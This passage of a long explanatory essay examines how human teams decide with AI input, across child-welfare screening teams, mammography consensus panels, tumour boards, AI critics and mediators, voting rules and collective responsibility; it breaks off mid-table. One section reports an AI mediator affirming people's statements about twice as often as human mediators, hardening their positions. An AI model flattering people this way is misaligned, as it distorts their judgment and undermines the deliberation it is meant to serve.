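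Whether the team matters is a practical question because meetings take a lot of staff time. *Review, Evaluate, Direct (RED) Teams* (Connell, 2023), a proposal to change Colorado's rules, estimates the total at more than 6,000 hours a month across the state. Under the proposal, at least two certified staff would review each report, with a supervisor's approval, and send it to a team if they disagreed or found it complex or unclear. The score seemed to help most in roughly those cases, but the trial can't show whether two people would have used it as well as five.

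### Who had authority and what they wrote down

Colorado has required every county to use RED teams since 2015, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *A Guide to RED Team in Colorado*. One member leads the meeting, one reads the reports aloud and one takes notes. The team has to decide what abuse or neglect each report alleges, whether it meets the criteria for a response, and how quickly to respond. A forecast of foster care placement does not directly answer any of these questions.

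The trial's teams needed unanimous agreement, but their members did not all have equal authority. Under the state rule reproduced by Connell, a certified supervisor had to approve every team decision by the end of the day. A supervisor also sat on each team and usually read out the score. A junior worker who thought the score was misleading might therefore have had to say so to her boss. Grimon and Mills did not collect members' opinions before the discussion, so the unanimous decisions could include some in which people gave way.

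The state rule also required notes that reflected the discussion and justified the decision. The notes reproduced in the paper vary considerably. One team recorded scores of 8, 2 and 1, noted that the family had used a crisis centre and that there were no marks or bruises, and offered voluntary services instead of an investigation. The team gave reasons for its decision but didn't record whether the low scores were among them.

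The original plan in the AEA RCT Registry called for every team with access to check the score and write it down, so that the researchers could confirm the team had seen it. But the notes for 27% of cases with an available score didn't include it. In some cases the tool was temporarily down, and in others the team may have chosen not to look, or looked and forgotten to write the score down.

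## How do hospital panels treat an AI's opinion?

In breast screening programmes, two radiologists often read each mammogram separately, which leaves a record of what each thought before the group talked. The Colorado trial had no such record. Researchers can use it to compare how a panel responds to a colleague's opinion with how it responds to an AI's.

### Two readers and a meeting

Screening follows a two-stage rule. Either radiologist can flag a scan that looks suspicious, and one flag sends it to the consensus meeting, which British programmes call arbitration. Those at the meeting then have to agree on whether to recall the woman for more tests.

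Arbitration procedures vary. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres. One held arbitration only when the two readers disagreed, and the other held it for every woman either reader wanted to recall. In the German programme described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), the two readers meet with a programme director. A radiologist who flagged a scan can therefore argue for it in person, whereas the software contributes only marks on the image and a score.

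### Five thousand flagged scans

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm added an AI as a third reader. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed the scans of 54,991 women. Two radiologists and the AI read each scan independently, and if any of them flagged a scan, it went to the consensus meeting.

| Who flagged the scan | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 women recalled |
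|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2 |

(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the total in the paper.)

When one radiologist had flagged a scan, the panel's recall rate was 24 percentage points higher if the AI had also flagged it, and 43 points higher if the second radiologist had. Yet the second radiologist's flag was a much weaker sign of cancer than the AI's. The panel found cancer in 0.5% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, 1.4% of those flagged by both radiologists, and 9.7% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. A rule that weighted votes by reliability would have given the AI's flag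 more influence than the second radiologist's.

In the first two rows, the panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Yet it recalled 29 women for every cancer it found in the radiologist-only group, compared with four to five in the AI-only group. The pattern was similar for invasive cancers alone, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, so it doesn't depend on the earliest, non-invasive tumours.

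A panel that treated every flag alike could have produced the same figures as one that set a higher bar for the AI. The higher bar is the more obvious interpretation, and an editorial about the study is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines* (Grimm, 2025). But suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, of whom 40 have a 25% chance of cancer and the rest almost none. A radiologist alone flags another 1,000, of whom 140 have a 3.5% chance and the rest almost none. A panel that recalls every woman with at least a 2% chance, whoever flagged her, will recall 4% of the first group and 14% of the second, and will find cancer in 25% and 3.5% of those recalled, respectively. To detect a double standard, researchers would need to know the chance of cancer among the women whom the panel only just decided to recall, which can't be worked out from the average for all recalled women.

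When only the AI flagged a scan, two radiologists had already seen nothing worrying in it, compared with one when only a radiologist flagged it. The panel may have been giving weight to those colleagues' judgment rather than mistrusting the software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports another possibility raised by Dembrower and colleagues, that the scans flagged by the AI contained signs that are harder for a radiologist to see.

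When Dembrower and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, they were still waiting for follow-up data on the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and the panel had not recalled. If many of these women developed cancer soon after the panel's decision, the panel was probably too strict.

### A panel that recalled more women

Lehnen and colleagues ran a similar arrangement in Germany with different software. The two radiologists between them sent 1,403 of 15,356 women to the consensus meeting, and the AI added 861 more. The study's totals let readers work out what the panel did with each kind of flag.

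| Who flagged the scan | Stockholm: recalled | Stockholm: cancers per 100 recalled | Germany: recalled | Germany: cancers per 100 recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22 | 17% | 6.7 |
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | 25% | 2.9 | 40% | 3.1 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 58% | 31 | 76% | 33 |

The German panel also recalled fewer women because of an AI flag than because of a radiologist's, and found cancer in a larger share of those it recalled. But it was nearly four times as likely as the Stockholm panel to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her scan. This seems to have made little difference to the cancers found, since scans flagged only by the AI accounted for 9% of all the cancers in Germany and 8% in Stockholm. The Stockholm panel may therefore have been rather good at picking out the few AI flags worth pursuing, although the women and the software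 differed too much for a firm conclusion.

As a third reader, the AI raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. It also gave the meeting 61% more cases to discuss and led to 149 extra recalls, 139 of which found no cancer. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, all of a relatively slow-growing type, and some of these might never have caused harm. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that one radiologist and the AI would have found 110 or 111 of the 115, but there were too few cancers to show that this pairing was better than two radiologists.

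### What happened to women the panel cleared

Warren and colleagues used old scans, so they could follow the women whom a panel decided not to recall. They took mammograms from 50,000 women at the two London centres and replaced the second reader with a Google AI. They excluded about 9% of the women, mostly because the AI could not process their scans. Working in pairs, 22 experienced screening readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration. For comparison, the pairs also settled the cases that the original two human readers had flagged. They then used records to identify who had developed cancer within 39 months.

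In 371 of the women, the cancer was found only after the original screening, through symptoms or at the next appointment three years later. The two human readers had flagged 51 of these women, and the arbitrating pairs agreed to recall 21. One human reader and the AI together flagged 124, and the pairs agreed to recall 31. Arbitration therefore reduced the difference from 73 women to 10. Across all cancers, the final detection rate was almost the same with the AI (49.2%) as without it (48.0%).

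The panels removed most of the AI's advantage, but they also removed many false alarms. Among the women who went to arbitration, the AI wrongly recommended recalling 3,124, and the pairs overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. About 4% of the women whom the AI flagged and the pairs cleared had cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study, so an overruled flag still indicated a higher risk.

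Mistrust doesn't explain all 93 cases. Experts had marked the tumour's true position in 84 of them. Of these, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, the tumour along with other spots in 20, and only the tumour in 24. In the other four, the woman had more than one tumour and the AI found only one. The pairs could often compare the scan with an earlier one, which the AI could not, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years looks harmless. The software also displayed its boxes without scores, so the pairs couldn't tell a strong warning from a weak one.

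Only one of these 22 readers had used AI before, and in a survey afterwards 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five answers. The readers also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. A panel that had used the AI for years might treat it differently.

The extra work created by the AI depended heavily on each centre's rule for which cases to discuss. Replacing the second reader with AI cut individual readings by 46%. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that discussed only disagreements, because the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a human second reader did, and by 22% at the centre that already discussed every recall. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively.

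Studies that leave out the panel can therefore mislead readers about what an AI would achieve in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) calculated that using an AI in place of one reader would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration. When real pairs made the final decision, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* leaves the consensus meeting out of its simulations, on the grounds that the meeting probably makes the AI look worse than it is. That is reasonable for testing software, but people running a screening programme need to know what the software and the meeting achieve together. According to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites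 is now testing AI as the second reader.

### When the AI reads first

An AI can also read the scan first and pass its marks to a radiologist, who makes the final decision without a meeting. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists in France acted as second readers. For each scan, a computer chose at random whether the first opinion came from the AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader would know which.

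Final decisions were less accurate when the AI gave the first opinion than when a radiologist did (80.8% compared with 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But after accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague.

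The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those about benign lumps. If an AI made more of the obvious kind of mistake, even readers who trusted it completely would correct it more often.

Sossavi and colleagues also report that second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had read the scan first (19.1% compared with 13.6%). These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's table of outcomes, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first opinions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

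Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases, they had not been told that the marks came from an AI, so unless they guessed, dislike of AI can't explain those dismissals. The tumours were mostly small or faint, which supports the idea that panels reject some correct AI flags because the doctors can't see what the AI detected.

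### An AI that decides how many people read the scan

In all these arrangements the AI adds one more opinion, but in the Swedish MASAI trial its score determined whether a second radiologist read the scan. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lehnen and colleagues put the reduction in reading work at 44%, which implies that only about one woman in eight still had two readers.

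The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening appointment or within two years.

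| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the true difference could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" these cancers is too strong. Gommers and colleagues met their goal of showing that the new system was not more than 20% worse.

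The improvement in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Going by the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it. Some of the additional tumours would have become dangerous, but others might never have caused symptoms, and finding a harmless tumour raises the share caught without helping the woman. This problem affects the interval cancer rate less, and on that measure the evidence shows only that the AI system was about as good as double reading or better.

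MASAI is still the best evidence that a programme can safely drop the second human opinion for most cases, provided it has a reliable way to select them. The trial can't separate the effect of that selection from the effect of the marks, because every woman in the AI group had both. It also provides little evidence about how radiologists deliberate with an AI, because only one radiologist read most women's mammograms.

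### Tumour boards and the problem with agreement

No biopsy can soon show whether a tumour board chose the right treatment, so most researchers have asked whether a language model recommends the same treatment as the board. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed this work and found agreement of 62% to 76%. They list 29 studies, but several are reviews, and only 14 report agreement figures for ordinary tumour boards.

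The top of that range comes from *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025), which followed 100 patients at a hospital in Van, Turkey. Specialists discussed each patient and agreed on a treatment plan. A doctor who had not attended then gave ChatGPT a written summary of the case and asked it for a plan. The board never saw ChatGPT's answer, so the study doesn't show how a board uses AI.

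Dogan and colleagues report 76.4% agreement, but this appears to be a different statistic, Cohen's kappa, written as a percentage. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if the board and the model each chose treatments at their usual rates but without regard to the patient. The board and ChatGPT both recommended surgery or initial drug treatment for most patients, so they would have agreed on about 32% by chance. The counts in the paper show that they actually agreed on 84 of the 100, which gives κ = (0.84 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 0.76. The raw agreement was therefore 84%, and the range in the review mixes two kinds of number.

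Agreement also depends on how finely researchers divide the options. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 179 patients with colon cancer in which a model's recommendations matched a board's for 70.4% of patients when there were three possible treatment plans. When the researchers merged two of the plans, so that the only question was whether to give further treatment after surgery, the same model's recommendations matched the board's for 91.1% of patients.

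Even a well-measured agreement rate can't show how often the model is right. Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 80% of its patients, and a model agrees with the board on 80%. The model could be right for anywhere from 60% to 100% of patients. It is right for 60% if it differs from the board only where the board is right, and for 100% if it differs only where the board is wrong and picks the best treatment each time.

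Boards also change their minds. Dogan and colleagues describe an earlier breast cancer study in which a board and an AI agreed on 73% of patients. The board then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed, without knowing what the AI had recommended, and agreement rose to 93%. Agreement could hardly have fallen, since the board reconsidered only the disagreements. Treatments had also changed since the original decisions, so many of the differences may have been due to when the decisions were made rather than the quality of anyone's judgment.

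Disagreements are often more informative than the overall agreement rate. Liu and colleagues found that models and boards agree most when guidelines are clear, and less when a patient is old, frail or has a rare cancer. Models tended to recommend more aggressive treatment. A board would be right to overrule the model if it knows something the written summary left out, such as that the patient can't travel to the hospital every week or cares more about comfort than about a few extra months. But a board might also depart from the guidelines out of habit, and an agreement study would count both cases as disagreements.

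In a trial of a board's own decisions, the board would need to see the AI's recommendation for only some patients, chosen at random, as the Colorado teams did with their risk score. Members would have to write down their own choices first so researchers could see whose minds the AI changed. Specialists who didn't know for which patients the board had seen the AI's recommendation could then judge the plans, and researchers would track which treatment the patients actually received, how long they lived and their quality of life. Liu and colleagues likewise call for studies that measure survival, side effects and quality of life instead of agreement.

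Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. To detect a rise from 85% to 90% in the share of plans that the specialists judge appropriate, researchers would need roughly 680 patients in each group, and several times that to detect a modest change in survival. If they randomised by patient, members who had seen the AI recommend a new drug for one patient might also remember it when deciding on another patient without the AI. Assigning whole hospitals to one arrangement or the other would reduce this problem, but many more boards would have to take part.

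## Which procedures can a team use to reach a decision with AI?

A tumour board that uses AI has to decide when members commit to a choice, what the AI does during the discussion, how many votes are enough, and who decides if members still disagree. For example, members might write down their choices before they see the AI's recommendation. Each procedure reduces one kind of error, but usually takes more time or increases another kind of error.

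### Voting before the advice or after it

If members vote privately before they see the AI's advice, their judgments stay independent. The five reviewers lost that independence when they copied the AI's score. Voting first also preserves doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, those with advice still withheld judgment only 7% of the time. A reviewer who can't judge the clinic may cast a firm vote once she has seen the score, and her colleagues won't find out that she needed more information.

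The drawback is that people defend answers they have already given. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, they mostly did so even when the AI was right.

Voting first can take a team of three about 40 minutes. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used a standard format, the nominal group technique. Members read silently for 15 minutes, took up to three minutes each to present their views, talked for up to 15 minutes and then voted separately. Members of a distributed team can do the silent reading without meeting, so the team loses little working time, but it has to wait for its slowest member.

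### A second adviser

An AI usually acts as an adviser, and a team can add another adviser as a safeguard. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this with people who worked alone, judging whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw a crowdworker's opinion of each review. They followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their accuracy did not change significantly. Those who saw opinions that often disagreed with the AI also took longer.

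Participants could not tell when to take a peer's disagreement with the AI seriously. When the peer contradicted the AI, the odds that participants followed the AI fell by roughly 60% to 75%, whether or not the AI was right.

A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. In a third experiment, the 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked at least once followed less of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, but only if their peers mostly agreed with the AI. Other differences between people who ask and people who don't may partly explain this result.

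The second opinions were often poor because Lu and colleagues chose peers by how often they agreed with the AI. A peer who agreed with it on only six of the 20 reviews could have been right on at most 11. A knowledgeable colleague might help more than these peers did.

Tsuchiya and Baba later found that dissent among AI advisers can also turn people away from right answers. In simulations by Berger and colleagues, the tiebreaker, who saw no advice, did better.

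### A critic in the discussion

A devil's advocate argues against a position so that the group has to examine it. People often play the part unconvincingly, or worry that colleagues will resent them for it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5. They had 350 people in 120 groups predict whether defendants would reoffend. Members predicted privately, saw a risk model's prediction, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's prediction became the group's decision.

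The devil's advocate challenged either the risk model or the members' initial majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. These four combinations, plus a control condition with no devil's advocate, made five arrangements.

Only the version of the critic that kept arguing against the risk model significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). For a yes-or-no decision, that is about seven percentage points at most. The result would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons with the control. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, although that was the main reason for adding a critic.

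The risk model's training data left out Black defendants with few prior offences, and the model was right in only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment. The critic didn't reliably help in these cases either, perhaps because the researchers had not told it about the gap in the data.

Groups with a critic were more accurate than groups without one, but they enjoyed the process less. They wrote about 200 more words and rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). An organisation that chose a procedure by staff preference would probably have rejected this one.

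Since then, researchers have tried AI critics that do more than object. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) looked at junior members of a group. One participant said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

The strongest new result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three strangers used a text chat to choose the best of three job candidates, with some facts known to only one member. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately. It did not have the candidates' ratings, which would have shown the correct answer.

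All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% of groups with it. But this measure counts a group that split two to one for the right candidate as a failure, so the AI could have raised the percentage just by getting members to agree. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply the following counts.

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
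|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three members agreed | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| All three agreed on the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of agreements that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The AI led to many more agreements, but they were only slightly more likely to be right. The extra agreements would still help a team that needs unanimity, because most of them were on the right candidate. A team that decides by majority might gain much less.

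An earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no significant effect on the final choice. It covered 1,475 people in 281 groups, some with a human facilitator and some with GPT-4o. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, and their task was easier than many hidden-profile tasks because members did not all favour the same wrong candidate at the start.

### An AI that drafts the agreement

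An AI can also draft a statement of the views that members share. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Each member privately writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to select the leading drafts. Members then rank those drafts and privately criticise the winner, and the system drafts again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

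One study compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group trained and paid to write statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. In other groups, 64% to 68% preferred the statement revised after criticism to the first version. Members' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. But the human mediators weren't professionals and had no chance to revise their statements.

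These groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A statement everyone can endorse is a useful result in such discussions, but the foundation still has to decide whether to fund the clinic. A draft could record why the reviewers disagree, as long as nobody treats their approval of the wording as approval of the decision.

The design also involves choices about fairness. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such a system can count all members equally or protect whoever dislikes the draft most. They add that the Habermas Machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the round of criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's more fundamental objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation,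 since Habermas did not make consensus its goal.

AI mediators can also be too agreeable. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 36.6% of an AI's messages affirmed what the person had said, compared with 18.9% of human mediators' messages. People who talked to the AI came to see their issues as slightly more important, which could make compromise harder. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

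### An AI with a vote

Zheng and colleagues gave an AI the same vote as the human members of a group. Each of the ten groups had two English teachers and an AI, who ranked three student essays together. A hidden operator controlled when the AI spoke. The teachers thought the AI made the result more objective, but it remained a secondary member because it couldn't follow the discussion or respond to new arguments.

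Current models follow a conversation much better, so that finding is dated. But an AI with one of three votes still decides any yes-or-no question on which the two people disagree.

### How many votes are enough?

Suppose the foundation refuses an application unless enough of its five reviewers support it. The next table compares reviewers who judge independently with reviewers who copy the AI 60% of the time. It uses the same accuracies as earlier, 70% for each reviewer and 80% for the AI.

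| Who must support funding | Independent: bad clinic funded | Independent: good clinic refused | Copying: bad clinic funded | Copying: good clinic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named decider | 30% | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Three of five (majority) | 16.3% | 16.3% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Four of five (supermajority) | 3.1% | 47.2% | 11.5% | 28.5% |
| All five (unanimity) | 0.2% | 83.2% | 3.9% | 57.7% |

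With independent reviewers, unanimity almost eliminates false approvals, because all five people would have to make the same mistake (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). But it also leads to the refusal of five out of six good clinics, because a single mistaken reviewer can block an approval. The two error rates would be reversed if one vote were enough to approve, as one radiologist's flag is enough to send a mammogram to a consensus meeting.

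The best rule depends on how harmful a false approval is compared with a false refusal. If good and bad applications are equally common, a majority is best when the two mistakes are about equally harmful. Requiring four votes is better once a false approval is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as harmful as a false refusal. Requiring unanimity is best only when a false approval is more than (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, times as harmful.

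Copying makes reviewers agree more often, so unanimity looks more practical, but it also makes false approvals about 16 times as common. If everyone has read the same score, requiring unanimity as a safeguard protects an organisation much less than it expects.

Consensus can do better than any row in the table if members exchange facts and change their minds for good reasons. It can also take a long time, and the last person to object comes under pressure to give in. Members may also agree on a wrong answer. Of 100 human groups that discussed a logic puzzle, 11 agreed on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one (Shao, 2026, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*).

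Naming one person to decide is the quickest option, and everyone knows who made the choice. She can be nearly as accurate as a group vote if she reads the other four votes first and usually follows the majority, but she loses that accuracy if she ignores them. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, since none of the experiments described here compared the two procedures.

### Members who lose the vote

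Under majority rule, some members may have to carry out a decision they opposed. Political scientists call their acceptance of it losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage, and then told each of them the decision had gone against them.

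About half of the participants had spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, including some of those interviewed, saw a chart of other participants before learning the result. A language model had used the interviews to predict how strongly each person on the chart supported the policy. Participants could open profiles and listen to people describe their experiences.

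| Effect of the chart | Standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group decided | +0.77 | < 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |

These figures apply to people who had not done the interview. Among those who had, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process reacted worse when they lost. In a real team, everyone has usually contributed, so the smaller figure may be the better guide. The interview itself made people feel more heard (+0.51), but that comparison is less secure because the interviewed participants had come back a week later, while the others were new recruits.

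People without the chart learned almost nothing about the others, so a simple list of colleagues' reasons might have worked as well. The chart also increased trust in results that the researchers had fixed in advance, using profiles selected to match. An organisation could therefore use such a chart to make an unfair process look fair.

### When the team is still split

A team that remains divided can vote again, ask an arbiter to decide or send the case to a higher level. Another vote makes sense if members have learned something since the last one, such as a new fact or a serious objection. Otherwise, it mainly puts pressure on the minority to give in.

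One kind of arbiter is the tiebreaker in the simulations of Berger and colleagues, who decides only when a first person and an AI disagree. If the people and the AI make independent errors, the accuracy is

p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)p_H + (1 − p_H)p_AI p_H,

where p_H is each person's accuracy and p_AI the AI's. With reviewers at 70% and an AI at 80%, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. That is almost as good as a majority of five reviewers, and it needs only 1.38 human judgments per case on average. In the real datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person.

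The benefit of a tiebreaker depends on the arbiter's accuracy. Compared with ordinary AI advice, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third of participants improved accuracy by about 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on how good the first person was. One from the least accurate third reduced it by 1 to 3 points. The foundation would gain nothing by sending its three-to-two votes to another reviewer who is right 70% of the time, because a three-to-two majority is already right that often. An independent arbiter who was right 90% of the time would raise overall accuracy from 83.7% to 92.5%.

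Those simulations did not include a live arbiter, who would know that others had disagreed and might learn who had said what. Sending a case to a senior manager has the same advantage if she is a better judge of it, but she may know the file less well and take days to reply.

### Simulated colleagues

Discussion takes people's time even if an AI does the drafting. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A team could go further by asking AI agents to play its absent members and using the agents' agreement to predict the team's.

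Shao's experiment is a warning against this. He took 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's original answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups when the model was in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% when it was in its reasoning mode.

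When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the agents couldn't rely on a familiar answer, the reasoning agents agreed in 98.7% of groups, and they agreed on a wrong answer in 74.0% of all groups. Discussion wasn't the main cause of the agreement, since reasoning agents that couldn't see one another's messages still agreed in 91% of groups on the original puzzle, presumably because they were copies of one model solving the same problem.

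Shao used one puzzle and mainly one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though a model from another developer also agreed too often. The result is evidence against replacing team members with agents. Agents are likely to leave out objections that a human reviewer would have raised, and the team may mistake the lack of objections for consensus.

### One application without a meeting

The foundation's reviewers in Lisbon, Warsaw and Toronto could handle the clinic's application in writing, as follows. The votes are invented.

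| Day | What happens | Tested or reasoned? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reviewers read the file without the AI's score. Each privately records a vote, reasons and any facts missing from the file. Two would fund, two would refuse and one can't tell. | Separate judgments: tested, mostly by pooling individuals' answers. The "can't tell" option: reasoned from experiments on individuals. |
| Tuesday | Software posts all the facts at once, without names or votes. An AI summarises them and asks a reviewer who wrote only one line for more. Everyone learns that the applicant once ran a similar clinic well. | AI summaries and prompts: tested in live chats. Posting facts without votes, over a whole day: reasoned. |
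| Wednesday | Reviewers vote privately again. Four matching votes would settle the matter, but three want to fund and two don't. | The four-vote rule: reasoned from the arithmetic. |
| Thursday | All five see the score of 41 at the same time, along with an AI critic's questions about it. They reply in writing and vote again. The vote is still three to two. | The critic: tested in live chats, with weak results. Keeping the score for close votes: reasoned. |
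| Friday | A more experienced arbiter reads the file and the new facts, but not the score or the votes. She decides to fund the clinic. | Tested only by recombining earlier decisions. |
| Monday | An AI drafts the reasons, including the two reviewers' objections. All five correct the draft before the foundation replies. | AI drafting: tested on political opinions. Its use for a funding decision: reasoned. |

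Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The team can complete about one step a day because 5 p.m. in Toronto is 11 p.m. in Warsaw. Many applications would finish sooner, since about 56% would get four or five matching votes on Wednesday if the reviewers judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. For an urgent application, the foundation could name one reviewer to decide after reading the other four votes.

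## Who is responsible when a group has decided?

If the foundation names one reviewer to decide, everyone knows whose decision it was. When several people decide, it is much harder to hold any one of them morally responsible, a difficulty Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands. Writing about government officials, he rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought they distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and willed, and then to examine their excuses.

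Later theorists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough to apply to a vote. Some hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. Others hold that it is enough that they contributed to it and could have avoided contributing. For the same vote, nobody may be responsible under the first definition while everyone is responsible under the second.

### Three reviewers voting in turn

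Suppose the AI recommends funding another clinic, and three of the foundation's reviewers consider it. The Lisbon reviewer votes first, then one from Warsaw, then the one from Toronto, and each sees the earlier votes. They approve the grant, and within a year the clinic has closed and the money is gone.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have done differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and gave counterexamples to it. Naumov and Tao interpret it strictly, so that a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, she could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever everyone else did.

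Let win_a(o) be the set of points from which person a can guarantee outcome o. It contains every end point where the outcome is o, and every earlier point where a has an action that can lead only to points already in the set. If the process ends in approval, a is responsible when the process passed through at least one point in win_a(refusal).

Applying this definition to every possible order of votes gives the following results.

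| Lisbon, Warsaw, Toronto | Majority rule | Who could have prevented it | Unanimity rule | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
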